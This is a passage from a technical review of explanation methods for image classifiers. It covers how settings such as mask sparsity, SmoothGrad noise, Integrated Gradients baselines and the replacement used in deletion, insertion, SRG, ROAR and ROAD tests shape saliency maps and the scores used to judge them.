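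On the EPIC-Kitchens videos, with a ResNet-based network, the full method's pixel mask kept 10.3 per cent of the pixels, compared with 50.4 per cent for Extremal Perturbations. The one-sided penalty explains only part of this difference, because a single mask with the same penalty but no separate choice of frames kept 21.1 per cent. The full method selects about a quarter of the frames and discourages keeping pixels in the others. If nearly all the kept pixels lie in the selected frames, they cover around 40 per cent of those frames, which is not especially sparse.

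Vasu and colleagues prove that a mask within the budget can remain a solution at any penalty weight. The proof assumes that small changes to the mask no longer affect the prediction loss. If every additional region still helps a little, as in the additive example, the mask grows until it reaches the budget, so the budget again determines its size.

Other recent methods replace or supplement the ordinary sparsity penalty, which is the same for keeping a tenth of the pixels fully visible as for showing the whole image at a tenth of its strength. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) warns that a mask can therefore achieve a low penalty by dimming everything evenly, and specifies a target distribution of mask values instead. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) and *EXP-CAM* add a penalty of $m - m^2$ per pixel, which is zero for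 values of 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. *SSplain* (2025), a method for retinal images, makes sparsity a fixed constraint but keeps total variation as a weighted penalty, to hold segments of blood vessels together. That weight needs to be chosen carefully, since the strip calculation suggests that too much smoothing removes thin vessels entirely.

### LIME's limit on segments

LIME has its own sparsity setting, the limit $K$ on the number of segments with non-zero weights. Many people also display only the top few segments. Like the fixed area in Extremal Perturbations, either limit determines how much of the image the map shows, regardless of how much of it affects the model's output. The area shown also depends on the segmentation, since three segments out of 21 cover about a seventh of an image, but three out of 60 cover only a twentieth.

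A strict limit also makes random error more visible. In the earlier example, 29 per cent of runs with 1,000 masks reversed the order of two segments with close scores. On a full map, the reversal is a slight change of shade, but if the limit falls between the two segments, one disappears and the other takes its place. The limit can also hide a real finding, such as the identification codes on scanned documents that ranked around 39th with SLIC segments.

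An alternative is to penalise the size of the surrogate's weights, which sets small ones to exactly zero. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) does this for classifiers of extremely large images. It divides each image into 256 patches and fits a sparse linear model to the classifier's outputs for 1,023 random masks and the original image. It chooses the penalty separately for each image by cross-validation, fitting the model on four fifths of the outputs, predicting the rest, and picking the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions.

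A surrogate model thus has a measurable objective for setting its sparsity, which learned masks lack. Cross-validation finds the weights that best predict the network's response to random masks. These may not give the explanation a reader finds most useful, but anyone can repeat the choice. Many patches end up tied at zero, however, so the map cannot rank them. A zero means that including the patch did not improve the predictions enough to offset the penalty. With fewer masks and noisier estimates, the same patch could get a zero even if the network uses it.

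## Noise, steps and baseline in gradient-based maps

The plain gradient has no settings, but for ordinary networks its map usually looks like scattered specks. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients average gradients over many altered images to get a clearer map, and the user has to choose those images.

### SmoothGrad explains a blurred model

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, worked out what SmoothGrad's average converges to. Let $f_\sigma(x)$ be the average output of the classifier $f$ over noisy copies of the image $x$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging and differentiating can happen in either order, so

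$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\epsilon)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\bigr], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side from $N$ samples. With unlimited samples, it would give the exact gradient of $f_\sigma$, a blurred version of the model. The blur applies to the model's output as a function of pixel values, not to the photograph. The choice of $\sigma$ therefore determines which function's gradient the map estimates, and $N$ affects only the error of that estimate.

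Suppose that a classifier's output jumps by 1 when the first of two pixels changes by a distance of 1, and by 3 when the second changes by a distance of 3. Each jump is really a very steep ramp, because a true step has no usable gradient. Blurring turns a jump of height $h$ at distance $d$ into a gentle slope, and at the original image the slope is

$$\frac{h}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

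| σ | First pixel (jump of 1 at distance 1) | Second pixel (jump of 3 at distance 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise almost never reaches either jump, so the map is blank. With $\sigma = 1$, the first pixel looks far more important, and with $\sigma = 3$, the second does. A pixel's score peaks when $\sigma$ equals the distance to its jump, then falls as the blur spreads the same rise over a wider range. Each row is correct for the model blurred with that row's $\sigma$.

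Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, proved a similar result for a variant that averages squared gradients. They break the model's response to pixel values into waves of different frequencies $\omega$. Taking the gradient amplifies the fast waves and adding noise damps them, so each wave counts in proportion to

$$\|\omega\|^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}.$$

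This weight peaks at a frequency inversely proportional to $\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasises. Maps made at different noise levels can therefore give conflicting attributions.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies: calculating the most informative $\sigma$ for each image, or averaging the maps over all values of $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. With either remedy, different users' maps agree, but they are not necessarily more faithful. On ImageNet, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.157 with noise of 10 per cent of the pixel range, 0.187 with the calculated $\sigma$ and 0.169 with the average. The range from 0 to 1 is also a choice, which they made for simplicity.

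Strong noise also pushes some pixels outside the range that an image file can contain, and *AdaptGrad* estimates this share at about 12.6 per cent. Very dark and very bright pixels are affected most. A black pixel leaves the range in half of the samples, whereas with noise of 15 per cent a mid-grey pixel does so less than once in 1,000. SmoothGrad therefore relies partly on the network's response to images with invalid pixel values, especially where a photograph has deep shadows or highlights.

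### How many noisy copies are enough

The same example shows how slowly the average can converge. Suppose the first pixel's ramp is 0.01 wide, with a slope of 100. With $\sigma = 1$, only about one noisy copy in 410 lands on the ramp. In nearly nine out of ten runs with 50 samples, no copy lands there and the pixel's score is 0. If one copy does, the score is 2, about eight times the true value of 0.24. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 41,000 samples.

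Real networks are presumably less extreme, but this may explain an odd result from 2020. Bansal and colleagues compared maps made at $\sigma = 0.2$ with maps made at 0.1 and 0.3. In the photograph where the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 differed most, more noise made the robust network's map smoother, as expected, but made the ordinary network's map noisier. With a fixed number of samples, wider noise can reach more varied gradients, which increases the random error. Raising $\sigma$ may therefore require raising $N$ as well.

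### Clean gradients from robust classifiers

Some networks' gradients hardly need smoothing. In the same study, the robust networks' plain gradients outlined objects, such as a goblet, while the ordinary networks' gradients showed specks.

Bansal and colleagues also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each photograph and compared the gradient maps before and after. For one photograph, their poster gives the SSIM for all four networks.

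| Network | SSIM between clean and noisy maps |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.22 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.47 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.81 |

Averaged over all the photographs, the Spearman correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average was at most 0.03, so a little noise reshuffled their pixel rankings almost completely.

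This bears on whether the specks reflect how a network classifies images or have a more superficial cause, which Smilkov and colleagues left open in 2017. If differentiation itself produced the specks, robust networks of the same design would have them too. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that adding noise during training made the maps cleaner, even without SmoothGrad. The specks therefore seem to come largely from real sensitivity to tiny changes in the image, which training can reduce. That sensitivity may still explain little about why the network recognised a goblet.

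### Does smoothing reveal or mislead?

Bansal and colleagues worried that smoothing could make an ordinary network look robust, so they compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the plain gradient of the robust one. The plain gradients of the two networks had an SSIM of 0.239. Increasing the number of SmoothGrad samples from 0 to 800 raised the average SSIM by a factor of up to 1.4, which implies a final value of roughly 0.33, still far from a match.

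The comparison combines two changes. Going from 0 samples, which is the plain gradient, to 50 adds noise and changes what the map estimates. Going from 50 to 800 only reduces random error. Random error makes a map less similar to almost any fixed map, so reducing it should raise the similarity to the robust network's gradient even if the two networks have nothing special in common. The test of Integrated Gradients has a similar complication, because it starts from the gradient multiplied by the image and then averages up to 100 trials, each with 100 steps.

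Ye and Farnia (2024) later found, in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, that smoothing makes maps of many different networks more alike. They compared pairs of networks on ImageNet photographs, using 15 per cent noise and 100 samples. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index of the two maps' top 500 pixels.

| Pair of networks | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
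|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s trained on different images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T (a transformer) | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

The growing resemblance to a robust network is thus probably part of a general effect, not a sign that SmoothGrad makes networks look robust when they aren't. Even after smoothing, the maps remained very different. The two ResNet-50s shared only about 109 of their top 500 pixels, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.122.

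Ye and Farnia describe a trade-off between stability across networks and fidelity to the original gradient. They prove an upper bound on the instability that shrinks as $\sigma$ grows, and a bound on the distance from the plain gradient that rises in proportion to $\sigma$. Some of the gain in stability comes simply from smaller scores. If an output stays between 0 and 1, no slope of the blurred model can exceed about $0.4/\sigma$, so strong noise makes all the scores small. The distance between two maps then shrinks even if they highlight different pixels. The overlap of the top 500 pixels avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

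Ye and Farnia recommend prioritizing fidelity when debugging a particular network and stability when learning about the subject of the images, for example which parts of an eye scan relate to a disease. SmoothGrad is a poor choice for a developer who wants to know why an invisible change flips a prediction, because smoothing removes the fine sensitivity responsible for the flip.

The original argument for smoothing gradients supports less smoothing than people use. Smilkov and colleagues saw gradients fluctuate widely between images that looked identical and differed by noise of only 0.01. That is a good reason to average over such images, but the noise they recommend is at least ten times as strong and makes the copies visibly grainy. The resulting map can still be informative, but "gradient of the model blurred with 15 per cent noise" would describe it better than "denoised gradient".

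### Averaging over superpixels instead

Another way to smooth a gradient map is to average it across neighbouring pixels. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, compute the gradient once, divide the image into superpixels and give every pixel in a superpixel $S$ the average score

$$a_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

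Like Ye and Farnia, they want maps from separately trained networks to agree. They prove that averaging within fixed groups of pixels never increases the distance between two maps. This holds for any grouping, even a random one, so the proof gives no reason to prefer superpixels. They therefore compared superpixels with other groupings on 200 ImageNet photographs, using the same number of groups for each. Scores are percentages.

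| Average over | Gradient, deletion | Gradient, insertion | Integrated Gradients, deletion | Integrated Gradients, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single pixels) | 14.0 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 60.5 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 13.4 | 64.4 |
| Squares | 21.4 | 58.0 | 18.5 | 61.8 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 21.2 | 49.3 |

Superpixels clearly beat the other groupings. Compared with single pixels, they improve insertion for both methods but worsen deletion for Integrated Gradients.

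Gong and colleagues also varied the superpixel size and measured fidelity by how well the scores of random regions predict the drop in probability when those regions are hidden. Small superpixels made the maps much more stable with little loss of fidelity, and sometimes improved both. Large ones made both worse. They recommend 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per image, far more than the 50 or so that people often use with LIME. On an image 224 pixels wide, each superpixel then contains about 25 to 50 pixels.

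Averaging also changes what the map measures. The score now describes how the output responds when a whole superpixel gets slightly brighter. If a network detects stripes, its gradients might be 2, −2, 2 and −2 on four neighbouring pixels, and their average is 0 even though the network depends on all four. This may be one reason large superpixels do badly.

### Why Integrated Gradients ignores the baseline colour

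At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the real image $x$, Integrated Gradients uses the image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, so pixel $i$ changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Adding up this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $1$ gives the total change, $f(x) - f(x')$, and pixel $i$'s score is its contribution to that total. A pixel that already has the baseline's colour doesn't change as $\alpha$ increases, so its score is zero however much the network depends on it.

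Suppose a classifier detects a black ball on a white background by subtracting the ball's brightness from the background's. With white as 1 and black as 0, its output is $1 - 0 = 1$.

| Baseline | Score of the ball | Score of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 1 in every row, so when a black baseline leaves the ball out of the map, the background gets the whole score.

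Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, the method gives blood sugar no importance, although that level would be fatal. They also found that a black baseline leaves the black parts of a killer whale unmarked in photographs.

### Choosing a baseline, or many

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives on Inception V4, an image network from the 2010s.

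| Baseline | How to make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | fill the image with black or another colour | gives no score to pixels of that colour |
| Maximum distance | set each pixel to whichever extreme is further away | contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blur | smooth the image | favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | draw each pixel at random from the valid range | pixels that match by chance score near zero |
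| Gaussian noise | add noise to the image | the same, and the user must choose σ |
| Training images | use other photographs | needs an average over many of them |

When the baseline is random or drawn from the training images, they recommend averaging the scores over many draws, a method known as expected gradients. With Gaussian noise as the baseline, this method closely resembles the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the image.

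Averaging over random baselines removes the gaps that appear where a pixel happens to match a single baseline, but it does not always remove the blind spot. For a linear classifier with weight $w_i$ on pixel $i$, the average score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i])$. With uniform noise, the average baseline pixel is mid-grey, so mid-grey pixels score zero. Averaging does help if a network responds specifically to mid-grey, because darker and brighter baselines both lower the output and so both give a mid-grey pixel a positive score.

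Sturmfels and colleagues tested the baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Training images and uniform noise generally did best. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline does better when the test replaces pixels in the same way. When they instead removed a box around each map's centre of mass, all the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than random maps. They don't conclude which baseline is best.

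The original 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues recommends choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the output itself. This recommendation doesn't determine which baseline to use either. In the ball example, all three baselines have an output of exactly 0, yet they give three different maps.

### When there are too few steps

Sturmfels and colleagues found that Inception V4's output rose early on the path from the baseline to the input and then hardly changed, so nearly all the useful gradients lay close to the baseline. The evenly spaced steps used to approximate the integral can miss such a short stretch.

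Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 2 per cent of the path and then stays flat. The scores should add up to 1. The results below come from dividing the path into equal steps and taking the gradient in the middle of each.

| Steps | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1 |

With 20 steps, the first point is 2.5 per cent of the way along, where the output is already flat, so the sum misses the rise. With 30, one point falls on the rise and contributes too much to the sum. The usual check, which compares the sum with $f(x) - f(x')$, catches both errors. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest judging the gap relative to the size of the output, and they used 500 steps. But the check can miss errors that cancel. If one pixel's score is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the sum doesn't change. Comparing the map with one made from twice as many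 steps is therefore a useful second test.

### Other paths from the same baseline

The scores also depend on the path from baseline to input, and the straight line is only one choice. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always smaller than $x_2$, so it gets the whole score of 1. If $x_1$ moves first and $x_2$ second, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets the whole score. If $x_2$ moves first, $x_1$ gets the whole score again. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles in the model.

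*Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates a practical drawback of the straight-line path. Near a black baseline, the path passes through dim images unlike anything in the training data. In Sturmfels and colleagues' example, most of the score also accumulated in that part of the path.

Researchers have since proposed many other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) uses the network's gradients to choose the order in which pixels change, starting with those that matter least. In its flower pot example, the map has less noise around the pot than the map from the straight-line path. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), other methods gradually sharpen a blurred image or keep the path within images that a generative model can produce.

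*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to reduce the dependence on a single baseline by sampling along the path. Suppose that a user draws baselines evenly from the line between $x'$ and $x$ and averages their maps. The score of pixel $i$ then becomes

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The extra factor $\alpha$ gives less weight to gradients near the baseline, where the images are least natural. But the factor $x_i - x'_i$ remains, so pixels with the original baseline's colour still score zero.

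The newer paths also have their own settings. In a comparison of such methods, *FRInGe* (2026) ran the blurring path with 100 points and a maximum blur of 10. For a path based on a generative model, it used 12 points and at most three rounds of refinement. That path ended at the model's reconstruction of the photograph instead of the photograph, so any detail lost in the reconstruction could not receive a score.

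## Why the scores for map quality depend on settings too

Much of the evidence for preferring one setting over another comes from deletion, insertion and SRG scores. These scores also rely on hiding parts of an image, so the tester must choose what replaces the hidden parts, how large the regions are and the order in which to remove them. A good score may result from those choices rather than a better map.

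### The test's own replacement

The linear classifier from the discussion of perturbation types has weights of 2 and 1 on two regions of brightness 0.5 and 0.9, so its output is 1.9. For each of four replacements, the table gives the deletion score, which is the classifier's average output over the untouched, half-replaced and fully replaced images. Lower scores are better.

| Replacement in the test | Region 1 first | Region 2 first | Better order |
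|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.93 | 0.97 | region 1 first |
| Mid-grey | 1.77 | 1.63 | region 2 first |
| White | 2.60 | 2.30 | region 2 first |
| Noise from 0 to 1, added to the region | 2.73 | 2.57 | region 2 first |

An occlusion map made with black ranks region 1 first, and one made with white ranks region 2 first. Each map scores better than the other when the test uses the same replacement as the map. The deletion score is lowest when the regions that lower the output most are replaced first. For a linear classifier, an occlusion map with the same replacement gives exactly that order, so anyone who knows the test's replacement can get a perfect score by using it to make the map.

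Maps that match the test have a smaller but still visible advantage on a real network. The earlier comparison of Shapley values made with inpainting and with the mean colour comes from a larger one by Blücher and colleagues, who made maps with four replacements and tested each set with all four. By SRG, the matching maps came first in three tests and were 0.0015 behind first place in the fourth. They beat the worst mismatched maps by 0.04 to 0.07. Matching did not decide how Shapley maps compared with other kinds of method. In the test with simple inpainting, even the worst mismatched Shapley maps scored 0.40, above the 0.35 of the best gradient-type method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. But a gap of 0.07 could easily reverse the order of methods with closer scores, such as the plain gradient (0.25) and Integrated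 Gradients (0.23).

### Two propositions about linear classifiers

*Back to the Baseline* works out which methods get the best possible deletion score on a linear classifier. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give pixel $i$ the score $w_i$. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and occlusion with black rank pixels by $w_ix_i$. RISE does too, because its score is half of $w_ix_i$ plus the same constant for every pixel.

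The first proposition concerns a test that replaces pixels with zero, meaning black. Let $u_k$ be the $k$-th of $d$ pixels removed. Adding up the outputs after each removal gives

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}x_{u_k}.$$

The first pixel removed counts $d$ times and the last counts once, so removing pixels in decreasing order of $w_ix_i$ gives the lowest total. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are therefore optimal, as the proposition states. The proof in the paper's appendix omits the minus sign but still reaches the right order.

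In the second proposition, the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel instead of replacing it. The noise averages ½, so the expected total is

$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}.$$

The best order now depends only on the weights, as the paper says. But the sum has a plus sign in front of it, so the total is lowest when the *smallest* weights go first. The paper concludes that the largest should go first, which would make the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal. They are the worst possible choice with this noise, because brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. The proposition would hold if the noise darkened pixels on average, and every order would tie if the noise averaged zero. The paper's corollary about insertion needs the same correction.

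The broader claim still holds, since the best order for one replacement is generally not the best for another, even in the simplest model. But the propositions don't describe the paper's own experiments well, because "uniform" noise there replaces the pixels instead of being added to them. The best order for a linear classifier would therefore follow $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, as it does for mid-grey.

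### Deletion and insertion on trained networks

*Back to the Baseline* used 11 replacements to score 14,000 maps for a ResNet-50. The replacements included flat colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled Fourier components (the waves that add up to an image). The deletion ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, tested with nine replacements and 6,000 maps.

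Insertion gave much steadier rankings on the ResNet-50 and slightly less steady ones on the transformer, but the researchers still distrust it. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing its internal network features with those of the nearest training image. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of the replacement. They argue that it therefore favours whichever map brings the network back to familiar images fastest, and that this hides the effect of the replacement.

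Part of this contrast follows from the shape of the curves. In deletion, the output is high mainly while the image is nearly intact, so most of the area must come from that stage. But a smaller area means a better deletion score, and the area is small when the output falls early. The share of the area can't show whether the output fell because the evidence was gone or because the image had become strange. The result therefore gives little reason to trust deletion, although it is a good reason to doubt insertion.

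### Removing information and staying in distribution

A good replacement for these tests should remove what the network uses without making the image unfamiliar. *Back to the Baseline* measures removal by how far the network's logits fall, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the usual replacements, those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar. Most were also not neutral, because the ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for an image made entirely of the replacement.

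The researchers reject inpainting as a solution for tests. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. When deletion removes the snow, the generative model paints new snow, and when deletion removes the dog, the model paints snow there too. The network's evidence never disappears, so a correct map gets a bad score. In another of their examples, one mask covered random pixels and the other a structured area, yet the inpainted images looked almost the same, so the two maps would have received similar deletion scores.

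They propose a replacement that depends on the network but not on the photograph. It is an image that produces as little activity as possible in the network's next-to-last layer. They keep the strengths $r$ of the image's waves at the average for the dataset, so that the image has some of the statistics of a photograph, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves line up:

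$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its next-to-last layer. If that layer's activity is zero, only the constants in the last layer affect the output. The resulting images differ a lot between networks, which supports the idea that no single colour is neutral for all of them.

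This replacement had a better trade-off than the others, but the way the researchers made it nearly guarantees that it lowers the logits. They also acknowledge that their search may miss the best image. In practice, deletion inserts pieces of this image into a photograph, and a piece next to half a dog may not be neutral even if the whole image is. Neither measure shows whether the resulting ranking of methods is closer to the truth.

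### The case for and against symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues keep the ordinary replacements and change the score. Suppose the replacement disrupts the network so badly that a random order of removal gives an average probability of 0.1 (the R-OMS score from earlier). Even a perfect map can then lower the deletion score by at most 0.1, but it can raise the insertion score by up to 0.9. With a gentler replacement and an R-OMS of 0.8, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2. The two limits always add up to 1, so SRG, the sum of the two gains over a random order, has the same maximum for every replacement.

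Their measurements fit this account. As R-OMS increased, the gaps between methods grew in the deletion test (correlation 0.88) and shrank in the insertion test (correlation −0.92). Each score therefore separates the methods poorly under the conditions where the other works well.

The 40 test set-ups mentioned earlier combined five replacements, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet-50, on 100 ImageNet photographs. SRG gave far fewer different rankings than deletion or insertion, and its rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Its scores also varied less. Across the 40 set-ups, LRP's gain over a random order had a standard deviation of about 0.10 for deletion and 0.11 for insertion, compared with 0.02 for SRG.

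Still, SRG does not remove all dependence on the replacement. In the two-region classifier, a map that ranks region 1 first has an SRG of 0.03 with black, −0.13 with mid-grey and −0.30 with white. The replacement changes which region matters more, and subtracting one curve from the other does not cancel that change because both curves use the same replacement.

*Back to the Baseline* found the same limitation on a trained network. It tested 12 methods with 10 replacements, and the SRG ranking still changed with the replacement. The paper describes SRG as no more stable than deletion and insertion, and attributes the earlier consistency to a lack of replacements that remove much information. Another possible reason is that all five of Blücher and colleagues' replacements put new content into the hidden region. Some of the replacements added in *Back to the Baseline* rearrange the region's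 own pixels instead, and on radar images that change alone reversed the sign of the scores.

Comparing more methods also produces more distinct rankings, even if each pair of methods is equally stable. Blücher and colleagues ranked six methods and a random order, which allows 5,040 possible rankings, while 12 methods allow about 479 million. SRG is a better default than deletion or insertion alone for common replacements such as a mean colour or inpainting, but its ranking may not carry over to a very different replacement. Consistent rankings also don't prove that a test measures faithfulness, since a test that ranked maps by smoothness would give the same ranking with every replacement.

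### Choosing settings to get a result

If an evaluation depends on its settings, someone can choose settings that make a particular method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tried this with deletion tests of LRP, the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP. They allowed three region sizes, three replacements for the deleted regions (two kinds of noise and a blur) and the option to normalise the maps, for 18 combinations in total. All of these choices are common in published work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the replacement from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last place to first.

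For each method, they then searched the 18 combinations for the one that most favoured it over the other two. The table shows the results for 500 small chest X-rays. Lower scores are better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method scores best when the settings favour it, although it leads by only about 2 per cent in the last two rows. On ImageNet and on a collection of clothing images, the plain gradient stayed first in all three searches. Other settings might still have moved it from first place, because the search maximised the difference between scores, not the favoured method's rank. On ImageNet, the plain gradient must have lost under many combinations of settings, because it came last on average over all of them.

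In a second experiment, Wickstrøm and colleagues tuned the settings for one method at a time, and LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.2 to 7.9. The drop is less dramatic than it looks because the scores, judging by their size, add up the network's outputs over all the steps. Doubling the region size would therefore roughly halve the score without changing the map.

Their remedy, Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods under every allowed combination and averages the ranks. If $A$ is the set of combinations and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ among $M$ methods under combination $a$, counting from 0, then

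$$\text{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}.$$

With three methods, first place scores 0, second 0.33 and third 0.67. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the plain gradient 0.41, so the first two were practically tied. Some of the published spreads look wrong. For example, LRP's average on ImageNet is 0.26 with a spread of 0.00. That is impossible, because ranks with no spread would all be the same and their average would be 0, 0.33 or 0.67.

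Averaging makes it much harder to get a method ranked first by picking one convenient setting, but the result still depends on which settings are averaged. Two of the three replacements here are noise, so noise counts twice as much as blur, and adding a second kind of blur could change the ranking. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen set can make manipulation easier. They also note that the ranks depend on which methods are compared, and that the computation grows quickly with every setting added. Fixing the list of settings before the test and publishing it would address part of the problem without extra computation.

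### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to train the network on images that contain the replacement. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unlike those it had been trained on.

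In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, train new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should fall sharply. By this standard, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than removing pixels at random. Two methods did far better than random: SmoothGrad with each gradient squared before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients.

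ROAR assumes that the new network needs the same evidence as the original. Suppose the original network recognises horses only by a watermark. A correct map marks the watermark and ROAR removes it, but the new network stays accurate by learning to recognise the horses themselves, so the correct map looks useless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect, and they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to look for a sudden drop once every copy of the information is gone. In the watermark example, accuracy would drop only after the horse was removed too.

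Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a second problem, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map removes the object, and the new network can read the answer from the position of the grey patch. They separate the effects with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the altered image $x'$,

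$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the image, as it nearly always is when a flat colour replaces the removed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network given only the masks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images.

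To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 each and the diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. With a flat colour as the replacement, the rankings of attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). With the new replacement, the correlation was 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Rong and colleagues therefore omit retraining and call the result ROAD ("remove and debias"). It took 33 seconds per attribution method on CIFAR-10, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

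### Smooth maps score well

Both tests are biased towards smooth maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023). In a 2026 version of the paper, blurring the maps slightly with a Gaussian blur improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. The blur was applied without access to the model, so by a basic theorem of information theory it cannot have added information about the model.

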